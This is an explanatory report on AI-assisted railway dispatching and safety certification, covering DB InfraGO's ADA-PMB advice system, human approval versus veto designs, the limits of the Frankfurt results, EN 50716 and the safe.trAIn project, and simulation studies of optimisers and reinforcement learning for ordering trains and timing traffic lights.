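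This may not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, a regulator could test a learned system without understanding it, for instance by swapping the companies that run two otherwise identical trains and checking whether the order changes. That would expose direct favouritism, though not always the indirect kind. Second, a formula that everyone can read may still be unfair. For example, a rule that minimises total delay can repeatedly make the same company's slow trains wait. With optimisation, that company can see the rule and dispute it, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule is fair.

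Deutsche Bahn uses learned software where the duty of equal treatment doesn't apply in the same way. Its regional train company, DB Regio, has a dispatching assistant in Stuttgart and Munich that learned by trial and error in a simulated railway. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) explains that the assistant advises DB Regio's own dispatchers and aims to improve punctuality for its passengers. The dispatchers can reject the advice. So the case against learned dispatching software depends partly on who uses it, because a train company, unlike the network manager, may put its own passengers first.

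### The dispatcher and the signaller

A dispatcher who accepts a recommendation can't carry it out alone. Under DB InfraGO's dispatching rules, as updated in the *Aktualisierungsschreiben zur Bekanntgabe 14 des Handbuches 42002* (2025), train dispatchers have no access to automatic route setting, and signallers carry out the dispatchers' decisions. Dispatchers may give signallers instructions but may not interfere with the signallers' responsibility for train movements.

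At present, the recommendations appear in a separate window. The dispatcher reads one, finds the trains on the main screen, decides whether the advice makes sense, and telephones the signaller. The signaller can object, perhaps because of a local problem the dispatcher doesn't know about. If both agree, the signaller requests the route and the interlocking checks it as usual.

DB InfraGO wants to replace most of these calls. In Zieger and Richta's example, train 1234 is on time, and a faster train, 567, is running behind it, three minutes late. A warning sign appears at the station where they conflict. The dispatcher clicks on it, sees that the software recommends letting 567 overtake, and accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the dispatcher accepts, the recommendation appears on the signaller's screen, and the signaller also accepts or rejects it. The two need to talk only if they disagree.

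The second approval adds most when the signaller has information the dispatcher lacks, and less if the signaller assumes the dispatcher has already checked everything. The dispatcher and signaller both need to see the reason for a recommendation. In the junction example, someone who looked only at the regional train and the intercity would reject the better order, because the reason for it is a third train further along the line. The planned display will show the effects of a change along with the recommendation.

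Some lines have no separate dispatcher to give the first approval. On 3 March 2025, DB InfraGO began a pilot between Munich and Lindau, and that summer signallers increasingly used ADA-PMB in their signal boxes. On stretches without a dispatcher, the software sends its advice straight to the signaller, who decides whether to accept it, checks safety and authorises the train to move. For the single-track stretches, Richta's team developed a new kind of recommendation, which suggests changing where two trains pass each other.

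These signallers may gain more from the software than a dispatcher would. A signaller is responsible for a small area and may not know that holding a train for two minutes will delay another one 30 kilometres away. But this limited view also makes it harder for the signaller to notice when the software is wrong about the distant train. The pilot replaces two approvals with one, which comes from the signaller, who sees less of the network than the dispatcher.

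### What the Frankfurt figures measure

DB InfraGO has measured the effect of ADA-PMB around Frankfurt. The team that manages bottlenecks there examined only recommendations about the order in which trains merge onto a shared line. Staff followed 7,183 of them, about 70%, and did not follow 3,048. Where they followed the advice, trains did about 100 seconds better on average in what Richta calls relative position, which appears to measure how late they run.

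The benefit varied widely by location. It was greatest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau, where the assessment fell at the start or end of a run. Richta gives no figure for the spread. The 70% and 100-second figures appear in Deutsche Bahn's slides from March 2024, so the measurement predates the Munich–Lindau pilot and doesn't show how well the software works there.

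It also does not show that the advice saved 100 seconds. Staff in Frankfurt chose which recommendations to follow, and they may have followed fewer when traffic was bad. Zieger and Richta write that staff do follow fewer when there are many conflicts. In a controlled comparison, the recommendations shown to staff would be chosen at random.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose trains lose no time at a junction in quiet periods and 200 seconds in busy ones, whatever order they run in. If 80% of the recommendations that were followed came in quiet periods, the trains involved would lose an average of 40 seconds. If only 30% of the recommendations that were not followed came in quiet periods, those trains would lose an average of 140 seconds. Following the advice would then appear to save 100 seconds per train, even though it had no effect.

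The comparison could instead understate the value of the advice that dispatchers accepted. They may have rejected advice mainly when they had information that the software lacked, in which case their own choice was better than the recommendation.

The 70% is also not quite an acceptance rate, because Deutsche Bahn says trains "were dispatched as suggested", which includes every case where the dispatcher would have chosen that order anyway. A dispatcher who never looked at the extra window would still have matched much of its advice.

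DB InfraGO could learn more from a simple trial in which ADA-PMB runs every day but shows its recommendations only on randomly chosen days. The company could then compare total delay on days with and without recommendations. Because the software only gives advice, dispatchers would work as they normally do when it is hidden. The planned accept and reject buttons would also help, because they would record dispatchers' decisions, which analysts must otherwise infer from the order of trains.

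### When there are too many calls to make

The main objection to approval is that it works worst when it is needed most. If a dispatcher takes 90 seconds to read a recommendation, find the trains and telephone the signaller, five recommendations in 20 minutes take seven and a half minutes to handle. Twenty in the same period take half an hour, so at least a third will expire before anyone acts on them. Zieger and Richta, who made ADA-PMB, call the present procedure unsatisfactory and admit that good advice is lost in stressful situations.

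They reply that the telephone causes the delay, and that people can still decide if consent takes only a click. If each decision took 15 seconds, the same 20 recommendations would take five minutes. That is a fair answer to the problem of delay, as long as the time is saved on the call and the search for trains rather than on thinking about the advice. A dispatcher who clicks through 20 recommendations in a row may accept them all without checking them, a habit known as automation bias.

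Supporters of a veto would let the software act if the dispatcher is too busy to respond, as in the Austrian project with its countdown. This is where the two systems differ most, because under the other system an unanswered recommendation lapses. Which is better depends on whether the software's plan beats the existing one in heavy, disrupted traffic, and the Frankfurt figures don't show whether it does.

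Bad data are the best argument for keeping human approval in the meantime. Richta (2025), in part 2 of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, warns that wrong or incomplete data almost inevitably lead to wrong results, and that people enter much of the data by hand. A dispatcher who has just heard about a closed platform can reject all the recommendations that don't account for it. If changes took effect unless vetoed, the dispatcher would have to stop each one before its countdown ended.

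Human approval doesn't remove every risk of relying on software. Richta notes that people may lose all trust in a system after a single error and then ignore its good advice too. She also warns that a railway becomes more dependent on such systems as they spread. She suggests that railways consider keeping backup technology that works without AI, and staff qualified to use it.

### Where ADA-PMB stands in late 2026

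The software has spread slowly. After Berlin, it reached the busy mixed-traffic line between Frankfurt and Hanau in November 2022. By November 2025, the Berlin pilot had ended and the software was working in four regions: around Frankfurt, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, between Munich and Lindau, and in North Rhine-Westphalia.

Much of the delay came from old control software, some of it dating from 1999, which DB InfraGO had to replace before it could build ADA-PMB into dispatchers' main screens. heise online's *New rail guidance system* reports that the replacement was originally due in September 2022 and that the company postponed it five times. The new software went live in June 2025. Richta cites a rule of thumb that IT and organisational change take 95% of the resources in an AI project and the model takes 5%.

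In November 2025, Richta told Railway Gazette International that the recommendations would move to the main screens by December 2026 and that digital messages would replace the telephone by the end of 2027. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives the end of 2027 for both steps. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced that the first step is complete.

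The latest official plan is the digital strategy that DB InfraGO presented in Frankfurt in May 2026. It lists the start of a gradual rollout of "AI-based dispatching" as a milestone, with benefits from 2027. The company estimates those benefits at 26,000 to 112,000 a year, but the presentation doesn't define the unit. The upper figure is more than four times the lower one, so even the software's owner is unsure how much it will help.

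## The case for keeping AI out of safety functions until it is proven

Many safety engineers want to keep machine learning out of interlockings, train protection and similar equipment until its makers can show how often it fails. They make the same demand of the software that drives robotaxis and driverless trains. They have little objection to AI that decides the order in which trains run or plans maintenance.

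Europe's railway software standard, EN 50716, marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for software at all four safety levels, as Röhrig (2025) explains in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*. Röhrig works for TÜV Rheinland, a German company that assesses railway equipment. The standard does not ban these techniques, but a manufacturer that uses them must justify the choice and would also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements.

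Missy Cummings, who directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University, is one of the best-known holders of this view in road transport. She flew F-18 fighters for the US Navy for three years, and told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that about one person a month died during that time. She blames the deaths on poor interaction between pilots and their new computers. In her slides *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (Cummings, 2025), her rule for generative AI is "Never in safety-critical systems". But she calls automatic braking and blind-spot warnings must-haves, because they work in the background while a person drives.

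### How a railway proves that equipment is safe

Railway engineers start with hazards, situations that could lead to an accident, such as a green signal in front of an occupied track. For each hazard, they work out the tolerable hazard rate, which is the number of occurrences per hour above which the risk to passengers would be unacceptable. This rate determines the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function that guards against the hazard.

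| Level | Tolerable rate of dangerous failure per hour | Average time between failures for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |

Interlockings and train protection usually have to meet safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), which allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of operation, on average. Engineers cannot confirm such a low rate by watching a system run, so they analyse its possible faults instead. Electronic parts break at random, at rates that manufacturers know from long use, and designers make sure that a broken part leads to a safe state. For example, two computers can calculate every signal separately, and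 the signals turn red if the results differ.

This doesn't help with design errors, because both computers may contain the same faulty line of code. Engineers can't calculate a failure rate for mistakes they haven't found, so the standards prescribe methods for avoiding them. The methods get stricter as the SIL rises and can include mathematical proof.

The manufacturer then presents all this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor examines the safety case before the railway may use the equipment.

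### Thirty-four thousand years

A manufacturer might prefer to skip the argument and simply test the equipment for long enough. Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *N* hours without failing is e<sup>−λN</sup>. To be 95% confident, engineers look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

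After 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can say that the failure rate is probably no higher than one per 1,000 hours. To show a rate of one per 100 million hours, they need about 300 million failure-free hours, which would take one unit about 34,000 years running continuously. A thousand units would need about 34 years. If one of them failed in that time, the requirement would rise to about 474 million hours.

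RAND researchers applied similar reasoning to cars in a 2016 paper quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*. American roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. By the 3/*N* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than that average. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can produce evidence about them much sooner. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wrote in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* in 2026 that no company yet had enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths.

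The formula also assumes that the device and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) pointed out in a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Taken literally, this would mean a company that updates its cars weekly could never collect more than a week of evidence, which is too strict if an update changes only the passenger's screen.

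### Why nobody can check a neural network line by line

Engineers trust interlockings because they can examine the design, although no interlocking has passed a 34,000-year test either. A station with 20 routes has 190 pairs of routes. Engineers can decide which pairs conflict, then prove that the program never allows both routes in a conflicting pair at once. If the proof fails, they can correct the faulty rule and check the whole set again.

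The same kind of proof isn't possible for a network that looks for people on the track. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that an ordinary component has a written specification, while the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. It is also impossible to test every possible picture. Even if pictures were only 100 by 100 pixels and each pixel were either black or white, there would be 2<sup>10,000</sup> of them, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

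Röhrig concludes that engineers can't prevent or find such errors by analysis, as they can in conventional software, but can only uncover them through tests. The safety case for a learned component therefore depends most on testing, which can never cover every situation.

The National Academies report compares an accuracy of 97% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with the one-in-a-billion error rate that engineers often expect of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because the 97% applies to single photographs, while engineers usually state the other figure per hour. A car's cameras take many pictures of the same pedestrian, so missing them in one picture rarely matters. But errors tend to come in runs. A network that fails to recognise someone in an unusual coat may well fail again in the next few pictures.

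On a test track, Cummings's team drove cars in hands-free mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times, and found that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian. This supports her case better than her objection that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", for which she cites chatbots that can answer the same question differently each time. Chatbots vary because they usually generate text partly at random, whereas a trained vision network normally gives the same output for the same picture, though its output for a new picture is hard to predict.

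### A learned driver with a simple guard

A common compromise is to let a learned component propose actions and have a simple, proven layer, which researchers call a shield, block the unsafe ones. In a test case from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a train learns to carry goods up and down a hill efficiently while a shield prevents unsafe moves despite imprecise measurements.

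Suppose a learned driver is running a train at 72 km/h, 300 metres from a red signal, and proposes to hold that speed for another second. If the train can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs 286 metres to stop, but after another second it would be only 280 metres from the signal. The guard therefore rejects the proposal and brakes at once, stopping the train 14 metres short of the signal. Engineers can prove that this rule works whatever the learned driver proposes, as long as the brakes perform as assumed.

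Train protection already guards against errors by human drivers, and the interlocking guards against errors by dispatching software. Both work because the signalling system gives them the information they need, such as where a train must stop or which track is occupied.

The compromise fails when the danger is a person on the track, because the signalling system has no information about that person. The guard would have to detect people itself, which is the task engineers turned to machine learning for. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a keynote by a Siemens engineer, assumes that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles on an open railway.

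A fixed rule, such as braking whenever a laser scanner detects something solid above the rails, can do part of the job. But a rule sensitive enough to detect a distant child may also stop the train for birds and plastic bags, while a less sensitive one may miss the child. Metros avoid most of this problem by keeping people off the track with walls, fences and platform doors.

Engineers can also combine several imperfect detectors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023) proposes this for driverless freight trains and relies on the detectors failing independently. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of people, and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. But if a tenth of each detector's misses happen in fog that defeats both, they both miss the same person about once in 1,000 encounters. The makers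 would have to prove that the failures are independent, and fog, darkness and shared training data make that harder.

### What the standards ask for

| Standard | Field | What it requires | How it treats learned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | Railways | Management of hazards and risks throughout a system's life | Still applies to the whole system |
| EN 50129 | Railway signalling | A safety case for electronic equipment | Still applies, but its usual evidence is not enough |
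| EN 50716 | Railway software | Development methods for each SIL | Not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | A search for dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun | Covers many typical perception errors |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles and similar products | A safety case that addresses a long list of topics | Allows it, and sets no maximum crash rate |
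| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | A safety process for AI, from the choice of data to testing | Written for it |

ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, comes closest to filling the gap that EN 50716 leaves. According to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), it describes how to build a safety argument for AI but doesn't specify the safety requirements that the AI must meet. A carmaker that follows it still has to decide how often its system may fail to detect a pedestrian.

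Rail and road may differ mainly in how binding their safety standards are. Koopman writes that the car industry is unique because nobody, in practice, expects its vehicles to conform to its own safety standards. He thinks this will change, but a robotaxi company can currently carry passengers in parts of the United States without the kind of independent assessment that a new railway interlocking needs.

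### What safe.trAIn found

The German project safe.trAIn was one of the most thorough attempts to write a railway safety case for machine-learning software. Siemens led the publicly funded project on a driverless regional train from January 2022 to March 2025, with 15 other partners, including three TÜV companies, which assess railway equipment. The partners built software to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track, tested it mainly in simulation, and wrote an example safety case.

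Zeller gives the target as "overall as good as driver", which the project took to mean missing no more than 1% of obstacles. It counted failures per encounter because regional trains rarely meet an obstacle. If a train came across a person on the track once in 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate would mean missing one person in a million hours.

By the same 3/*N* rule, only about 300 encounters without a miss would show a miss rate below 1%, provided those encounters were typical of real ones. If the team wanted the same confidence for each of 50 combinations of weather, light, clothing and posture, it would need 15,000 encounters. Developers cannot put children in front of moving trains to test the system, so they also use computer-generated scenes.

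Zeller and Schnitzer, who both work for Siemens, list 22 ways in which learned software can undermine safety. The project found methods for most of them, but couldn't show that it had dealt with four: the gap between computer-generated and real images, unreliable results in rare situations, uncertainty in the network's output, and changes in the data after the train enters service. Zeller and Schnitzer dismissed the concern that obstacles might change, because "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". Human bodies won't change in that time, but a detector trained before e-scooters became common might have trouble with someone pushing one across the rails.

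The assessors were not convinced by the detection system, which did not reach its required range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. A train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared can stop within 600 metres from about 104 km/h, so with a shorter detection range, trains would have to run more slowly. Röhrig, for TÜV Rheinland, found the detection performance insufficient and the safety case unconvincing in many respects. He questioned how the project chose its thresholds, whether its tests were representative, and its use of heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that influenced the network but which people interpret subjectively. It was also unclear whether combining the detectors improved the result.

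The project added a "section 2½" to the usual railway safety report to cover uncertainties typical of learned software. It focuses on dangerous failures that tests have revealed but developers can't remove, often because retraining the network to fix one error may cause others. A conventional interlocking with a known dangerous error would normally not go into service until someone had corrected it.

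Both TÜV companies consider the method promising if engineers apply it more thoroughly. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* is more positive and concludes that the project demonstrated how to develop and validate trustworthy AI for railways. But Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, led the work on the safety case, so the TÜV companies' judgement deserves more weight. The results also come from a research prototype from early 2025. Siemens Mobility's Marc Ludwig has since told Global Railway Review that another project, AutomatedTrain, demonstrates that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. A demonstration of feasibility is far from enough to prove a failure rate.

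Some of the remaining work is organisational. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) sets out safety requirements for software that drives trains, but says it is unclear whether anyone had planned the time and staff to add them to the system's specification.

### Human drivers never passed such a test

Supporters of automation reply that human drivers have never had to prove a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. Skeptic describes human drivers as the "control group" against which automation is compared.

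European railway law allows this argument. A manufacturer can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes, by comparing the new system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or by estimating the risk directly. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that a human driver can serve as the similar system. Both work at a research centre of Germany's Federal Railway Authority but don't speak for it. In *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, Braband expects many hazards to need a direct estimate because no suitable system exists for comparison.

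The comparison would set a low standard in some respects. Tagiew and Balaji cite accident data from an unnamed European region, which suggest that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions with obstacles in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. They also cite German field tests in which drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night. At the braking rate used above, a train travelling faster than 66 km/h cannot stop within 240 metres. The 600-metre range that safe.trAIn failed to reach is two and a half times that daytime distance.

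It is harder to say how often drivers miss an obstacle entirely. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements of how quickly 43 train drivers in simulators reacted to coloured cubes, but the data don't include how many cubes they missed. The 1% target drew partly on an earlier project's theoretical estimates of drivers' error rates, a method that Tagiew and Balaji describe as the least realistic. So even if a detector met the target, its makers could not be sure it was as good as a driver.

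Safety engineers also argue that passing a driving test is stronger evidence of safe driving for a person than for a machine. An examiner can assume that a learner already recognises a child, even one in a Halloween costume, but can't assume this of a neural network. Koopman adds that if every car in a city drove as well as an average 18-year-old with a licence, the roads could become more dangerous than they are now. Society accepts young drivers because they are few and become safer with age.

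Koopman accepts that automated cars should be no worse than human drivers on average, but sees this as only one of several conditions. He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that the remaining victims are all children on crossings near schools, hit by cars that ran red lights. He expects the public to reject such cars, so he wants automated cars to meet separate limits too, for instance on breaking traffic laws and on shifting risk to pedestrians.

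The example is a good reason to look beyond averages, but it doesn't show that 40,000 deaths would be better than 10,000. A regulator could keep the cars on the road and order the company to fix the fault, perhaps banning them from school zones until then. Koopman calls the example extreme and doesn't demand perfection. He sees no reason to delay a car that meets all the conditions.

Waiting for a detector that satisfies EN 50716 also carries a risk, because in the meantime trains run with drivers who can't avoid most collisions with obstacles. Railways can reduce that risk by installing an unproven detector as an extra warning for the driver. If it misses someone, the driver is no worse off than before, unless the driver has stopped watching the track.

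### Where the three views part

Almost everyone in this debate would keep the conventional interlocking. They disagree on the following points:

- Does software order trains and time traffic lights better than people do, especially during disruption? Those who want it to act alone say yes. Those who want it only to advise say that staff often have information it lacks.
- How much do driverless metros prove? Supporters of delegation cite decades of operation. Safety engineers reply that metros keep people off the track, so their trains never had to detect a person reliably at 600 metres.
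- Do robotaxis crash less than human drivers, and is a lower average enough? Waymo cites its injury figures, while Koopman also asks about deaths and about who bears the remaining risk.
- Can developers learn about rare situations after cars are in service? Robotaxi companies count on correcting the whole fleet after an incident. Safety engineers want evidence beforehand that the car will recognise the limits of what it can handle.
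- Can a person catch the machine's mistakes? The case for advisory software depends on this, and so does much of the case for a veto or for remote staff.
- Who has to prove what, and when? RAND's argument puts the burden on those who would delay a car that is slightly safer than a human driver. The safety engineers put it on the manufacturer, before the first passenger gets in.

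## Does AI manage traffic better than people? Trains and traffic lights

Researchers have often shown that software can decide the order of trains or time traffic lights better than some alternative, but they have seldom compared it with working dispatchers or up-to-date signal timings. Most tests are simulations, which use a computer model of the traffic. Some systems reach a pilot, in which they handle live traffic for a limited time, and a few enter daily operation. One of the few direct comparisons between software and dispatchers took place almost twenty years ago in the Milan metro.

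### Eight pairs of hours in Milan

At Sesto, the main terminal station of the Milan metro, trains follow each other every 90 seconds at peak times, and each has to reach a platform, reverse and leave. ATM, which runs the metro, wanted software to choose the routes and the order of trains there and at other terminals. *Real-Time Traffic Control in Railway Systems* (Mannino, 2011) describes the resulting system, which read the positions of trains and signals, calculated a plan and sent the next moves, all within five seconds. That left less than one second for the optimisation. Under the contract, ATM would accept the software only if it did better than the human operators.

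Software and dispatchers are hard to compare directly because they can't control the same trains at the same time. In *Integer Programming Techniques for Train Dispatching in Mass Transit and Main Line*, Lamorgese, Mannino and Piacentini describe how ATM's engineers picked eight pairs of one-hour slots with equivalent traffic at one terminal. In each pair, the software controlled the trains for one hour and dispatchers controlled them for the other. On average, the software did about 8% better at both keeping to the timetable and keeping the gaps between trains regular. It went into daily operation in July 2007 and ran until 2009.

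An 8% gain is modest. If trains under human control strayed from the timetable by a minute on average, the software would have cut that by about five seconds. Mannino and colleagues helped build the system. They report only the average, so one bad hour for the dispatchers could account for much of the difference. But the test used real trains and compared the software with the people who would otherwise have done the job, which hardly any later study has done.

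Managing trains at a metro terminal is also a small problem. A main-line dispatcher has far more options to compare, which favours software, but also handles more events that nobody has entered into a computer, and people are better placed to deal with those.

The same group's software later moved to main lines. It has advised dispatchers on Italian regional lines since 2011, and it began advising them on a line in southern Norway in 2014. In eastern Latvia, a system that engineers were commissioning in 2015 sends its decisions about freight trains straight to the signalling equipment, but a person must approve its decisions about passenger trains. Lamorgese and colleagues report that dispatchers follow the advice in almost all cases. This shows that dispatchers find the advice acceptable, but not that it makes trains run better.

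### Seven demonstrations and one measure of delay

Europe's Rail presented a new generation of these systems in Sweden in May 2026. Its posters cover the Austrian project described earlier, in which the system acts automatically when a countdown ends, and several others that set the order of trains or resolve conflicts between them.

| Developer and place | Setting | Reported result | Role of staff |
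|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF and Gustave Eiffel University, Paris Saint-Lazare and one other site | Simulation | Average delay 50% to 60% lower than under the original plan | None |
| Austrian Federal Railways | Simulation | Conflicts among up to 79 trains resolved in under 10 seconds | Veto |
| Siemens, Narvik–Bjørnfjell, Norway | Demonstration with example incidents | Plan for the next two hours within 20 seconds | Approval |
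| Enyse, with Spanish network data | Laboratory | Proposals in under a minute | Approval |
| Indra, Tallinn–Paldiski, Estonia | Laboratory, with a real timetable | Conflicts resolved until traffic was stable | Manual control afterwards |
| Mermec, Italy | Prototype | Operating rules consistently respected | Approval, or none in automatic mode |
| RISE and the Swedish Transport Administration | Trial on a line in southern Sweden | Running-time predictions better than the controller expected | Controller uses it in real time |

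Only the French poster gives a figure for delay. The other sources report calculation speed, workload or users' opinions, which matter to a control room but don't show that passengers would arrive sooner. A plan calculated in ten seconds can still be worse than the one a dispatcher would have chosen.

The Spanish system is the most unusual because it uses two large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. One, the Solver, proposes a way to resolve a conflict, and the other, the Critic, challenges the proposal. This may catch some mistakes, but both models can miss the same error, and neither offers the proof that an optimiser can. A network controller has to approve each solution. Enyse gives no success rate and is still testing the software for depots and terminal stations.

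In Indra's system for the Estonian rail network, the dispatcher switches on automatic conflict resolution when many conflicts are coming up, and the system returns to manual control once traffic is stable. Indra considers manual control more effective in stable traffic because experienced dispatchers have a wider range of ways to resolve a conflict. This is nearly the reverse of the usual plan, in which software handles routine traffic and people take over when problems arise. Indra's approach suits many ordinary conflicts at once, but not a signalling failure.

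The Swedish trial is the closest to ordinary practice. On a single-track section near Växjö, a machine-learning model predicted how long each train would take to reach the next passing place, an optimiser adjusted the plan for where trains should meet, and a traffic controller used the result in real time. The controller can soon compare the model's predictions with what the trains do.

### Beating the timetable is easy

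The French result is large, and the test was demanding. It simulated three hours of traffic at Saint-Lazare, a Paris station with 27 platforms and around 100 trains an hour, and updated the plan as the simulated trains moved. The improvement remained "remarkable" even with imprecise data. But it was measured against applying the original plan, which no competent dispatcher does when trains are late.

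A small example shows how weak that comparison can be. Train A is due through a junction at 10:00 and train B at 10:03, but A is running 20 minutes late. If the railway keeps to the planned order, B waits for A and passes at 10:23, so the two trains are 40 minutes late in total. If B goes first, only A is late, which halves the total delay to 20 minutes. Anyone in the control room would have made that change without a computer. Some of the 50% to 60% at Saint-Lazare must come from decisions as obvious as this one, though the poster doesn't show how much.

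A slightly better baseline is "first come, first served", where the train that can pass first does so. A team that includes some of the same French researchers used this baseline in *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management*. In their system, each train's software proposes plans for that train and its neighbours, and the programs then agree on a compatible set. They simulated 93 trains on a busy line in Lombardy under 35 patterns of delay.

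The system cut total delay by about 28% compared with a first-come, first-served rule, but by only 4% compared with a good central optimiser and 2% compared with a stronger version of that optimiser. Nobody has measured where human dispatchers fall in this range, but they are probably somewhere between the simple rule and the optimiser, since they know when to break the rule but can't compare thousands of plans.

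According to *DISPLIB*, no published algorithm solves all relevant dispatching problems well in the time available. In 81% of its runs, the central optimiser in Lombardy could not prove within an hour that it had found the best plan, but its plans were nearly optimal, on average within 0.5% of the proven minimum.

### Trains that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software learns from the consequences of its own actions. It observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is simply a number. Over many attempts, it adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. In the multi-agent version, each train is a separate agent that makes its own choices but has to share the track with the others. If *r* is the reward at each step *t*, each agent tries to maximise

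$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes early rewards worth more than late ones. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of an immediate one.

Schneider, Roets and colleagues describe the German system for the Magdeburg area, which has 29 stations, in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each simulated train receives information about the tracks, points and trains ahead of it, plus a summary of more distant trains. It then chooses a speed and sets the next points. It earns a reward of 1 for each stop it reaches and 1 for its final destination. All the trains use the same neural network, so each can benefit from the others' experience. Training took about 72 hours and covered 13 million steps of 20 seconds, or roughly eight years of simulated time.

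With ten trains around one busy station, every train completed its run. On the full network, with 17 to 41 trains, 94% of trains did, and the figure was the same after the researchers blocked an important track. The software also moved trains that the closure did not directly affect to make way for those it did.

The comparison was again weak, because no competent dispatcher would work like the "greedy" alternative. It ran every train at full speed, picked among possible routes at random and did not coordinate the trains. It completed only about 15% of runs on the full network, mostly because trains blocked each other.

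At a 94% success rate, two or three trains out of 41 never finish. Schneider and colleagues call the results "promising though not yet perfect" and want to reward cooperation more explicitly. Their reward also leaves out the timetable, so the software learns to get trains to their stops quickly, but not necessarily to keep connections or share delay fairly.

According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the system's main advantage is speed, since classical methods take far longer. But in the Lombardy simulations, the stronger central optimiser planned for up to about 40 trains in three minutes, and its plans were on average within about 4% of the proven minimum. The two networks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that an optimiser can often find a good plan long before it can prove that the plan is the best.

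Other researchers use Flatland, a simplified railway simulator in which trains move across a grid. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, write that reinforcement learning often does worse in Flatland than operations research. They attribute part of the problem to the fact that each train departs only once but then needs many routing decisions, so a single network has few examples from which to learn the departure decision, which matters most for congestion. They therefore trained one network to decide when a train should enter the tracks and another to steer it afterwards.

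In the hardest test of Castagna and colleagues' method, with 80 trains on a small map, about half the trains reached their destinations. No more than 5% got stuck permanently, and most of the others did not set off in time. The method still did better than the alternatives, including a planner based on operations research. But Castagna and colleagues ran all trains at the same speed, so about 64 were moving at once instead of 46. They acknowledge that the rival methods were designed for mixed speeds and did worse under the new conditions. They also assume perfect communication and no shortage of staff or trains, and they treat reducing delay as a secondary aim.

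Dispatching trains may not require machine learning. In *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (2026), Ließner, Renold and colleagues describe a method with fixed rules. Trains reserve track a short way ahead, and a rule ensures that none has to wait forever. Every train reached its destination in all five test scenarios, but this method too has only been tested in a simulator, without real signalling or timetables.

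Conventional methods also did well in an international dispatching competition that ended in 2025. The organisers, DISPLIB (2025), gave first prize to a tree search, which works through branching sequences of decisions. Second prize went to a combination of two methods, and third to mathematical optimisation with added rules of thumb. The case for using learned software to order trains so far rests on its speed in simulation. The systems that railways use, including ADA-PMB, are based on optimisation.

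### How traffic lights adapt

The oldest traffic lights follow a fixed schedule based on counts of cars. Others have detectors under the road and can lengthen a green light, or skip one when nobody is waiting. Adaptive signals adjust several junctions together as traffic changes. Aleksandar Stevanovic of the University of Pittsburgh told Scientific American that only about 4% to 5% of American signals are adaptive (*Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*).

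The basic calculation is simple. Suppose cars leave a queue one every two seconds, and the main road and the side road each get 20 seconds of green. If 14 cars are waiting on the main road and four on the side road, four cars on the main road miss the green, while 12 seconds of the side road's green go unused. Moving eight seconds from the side road to the main road clears both queues.

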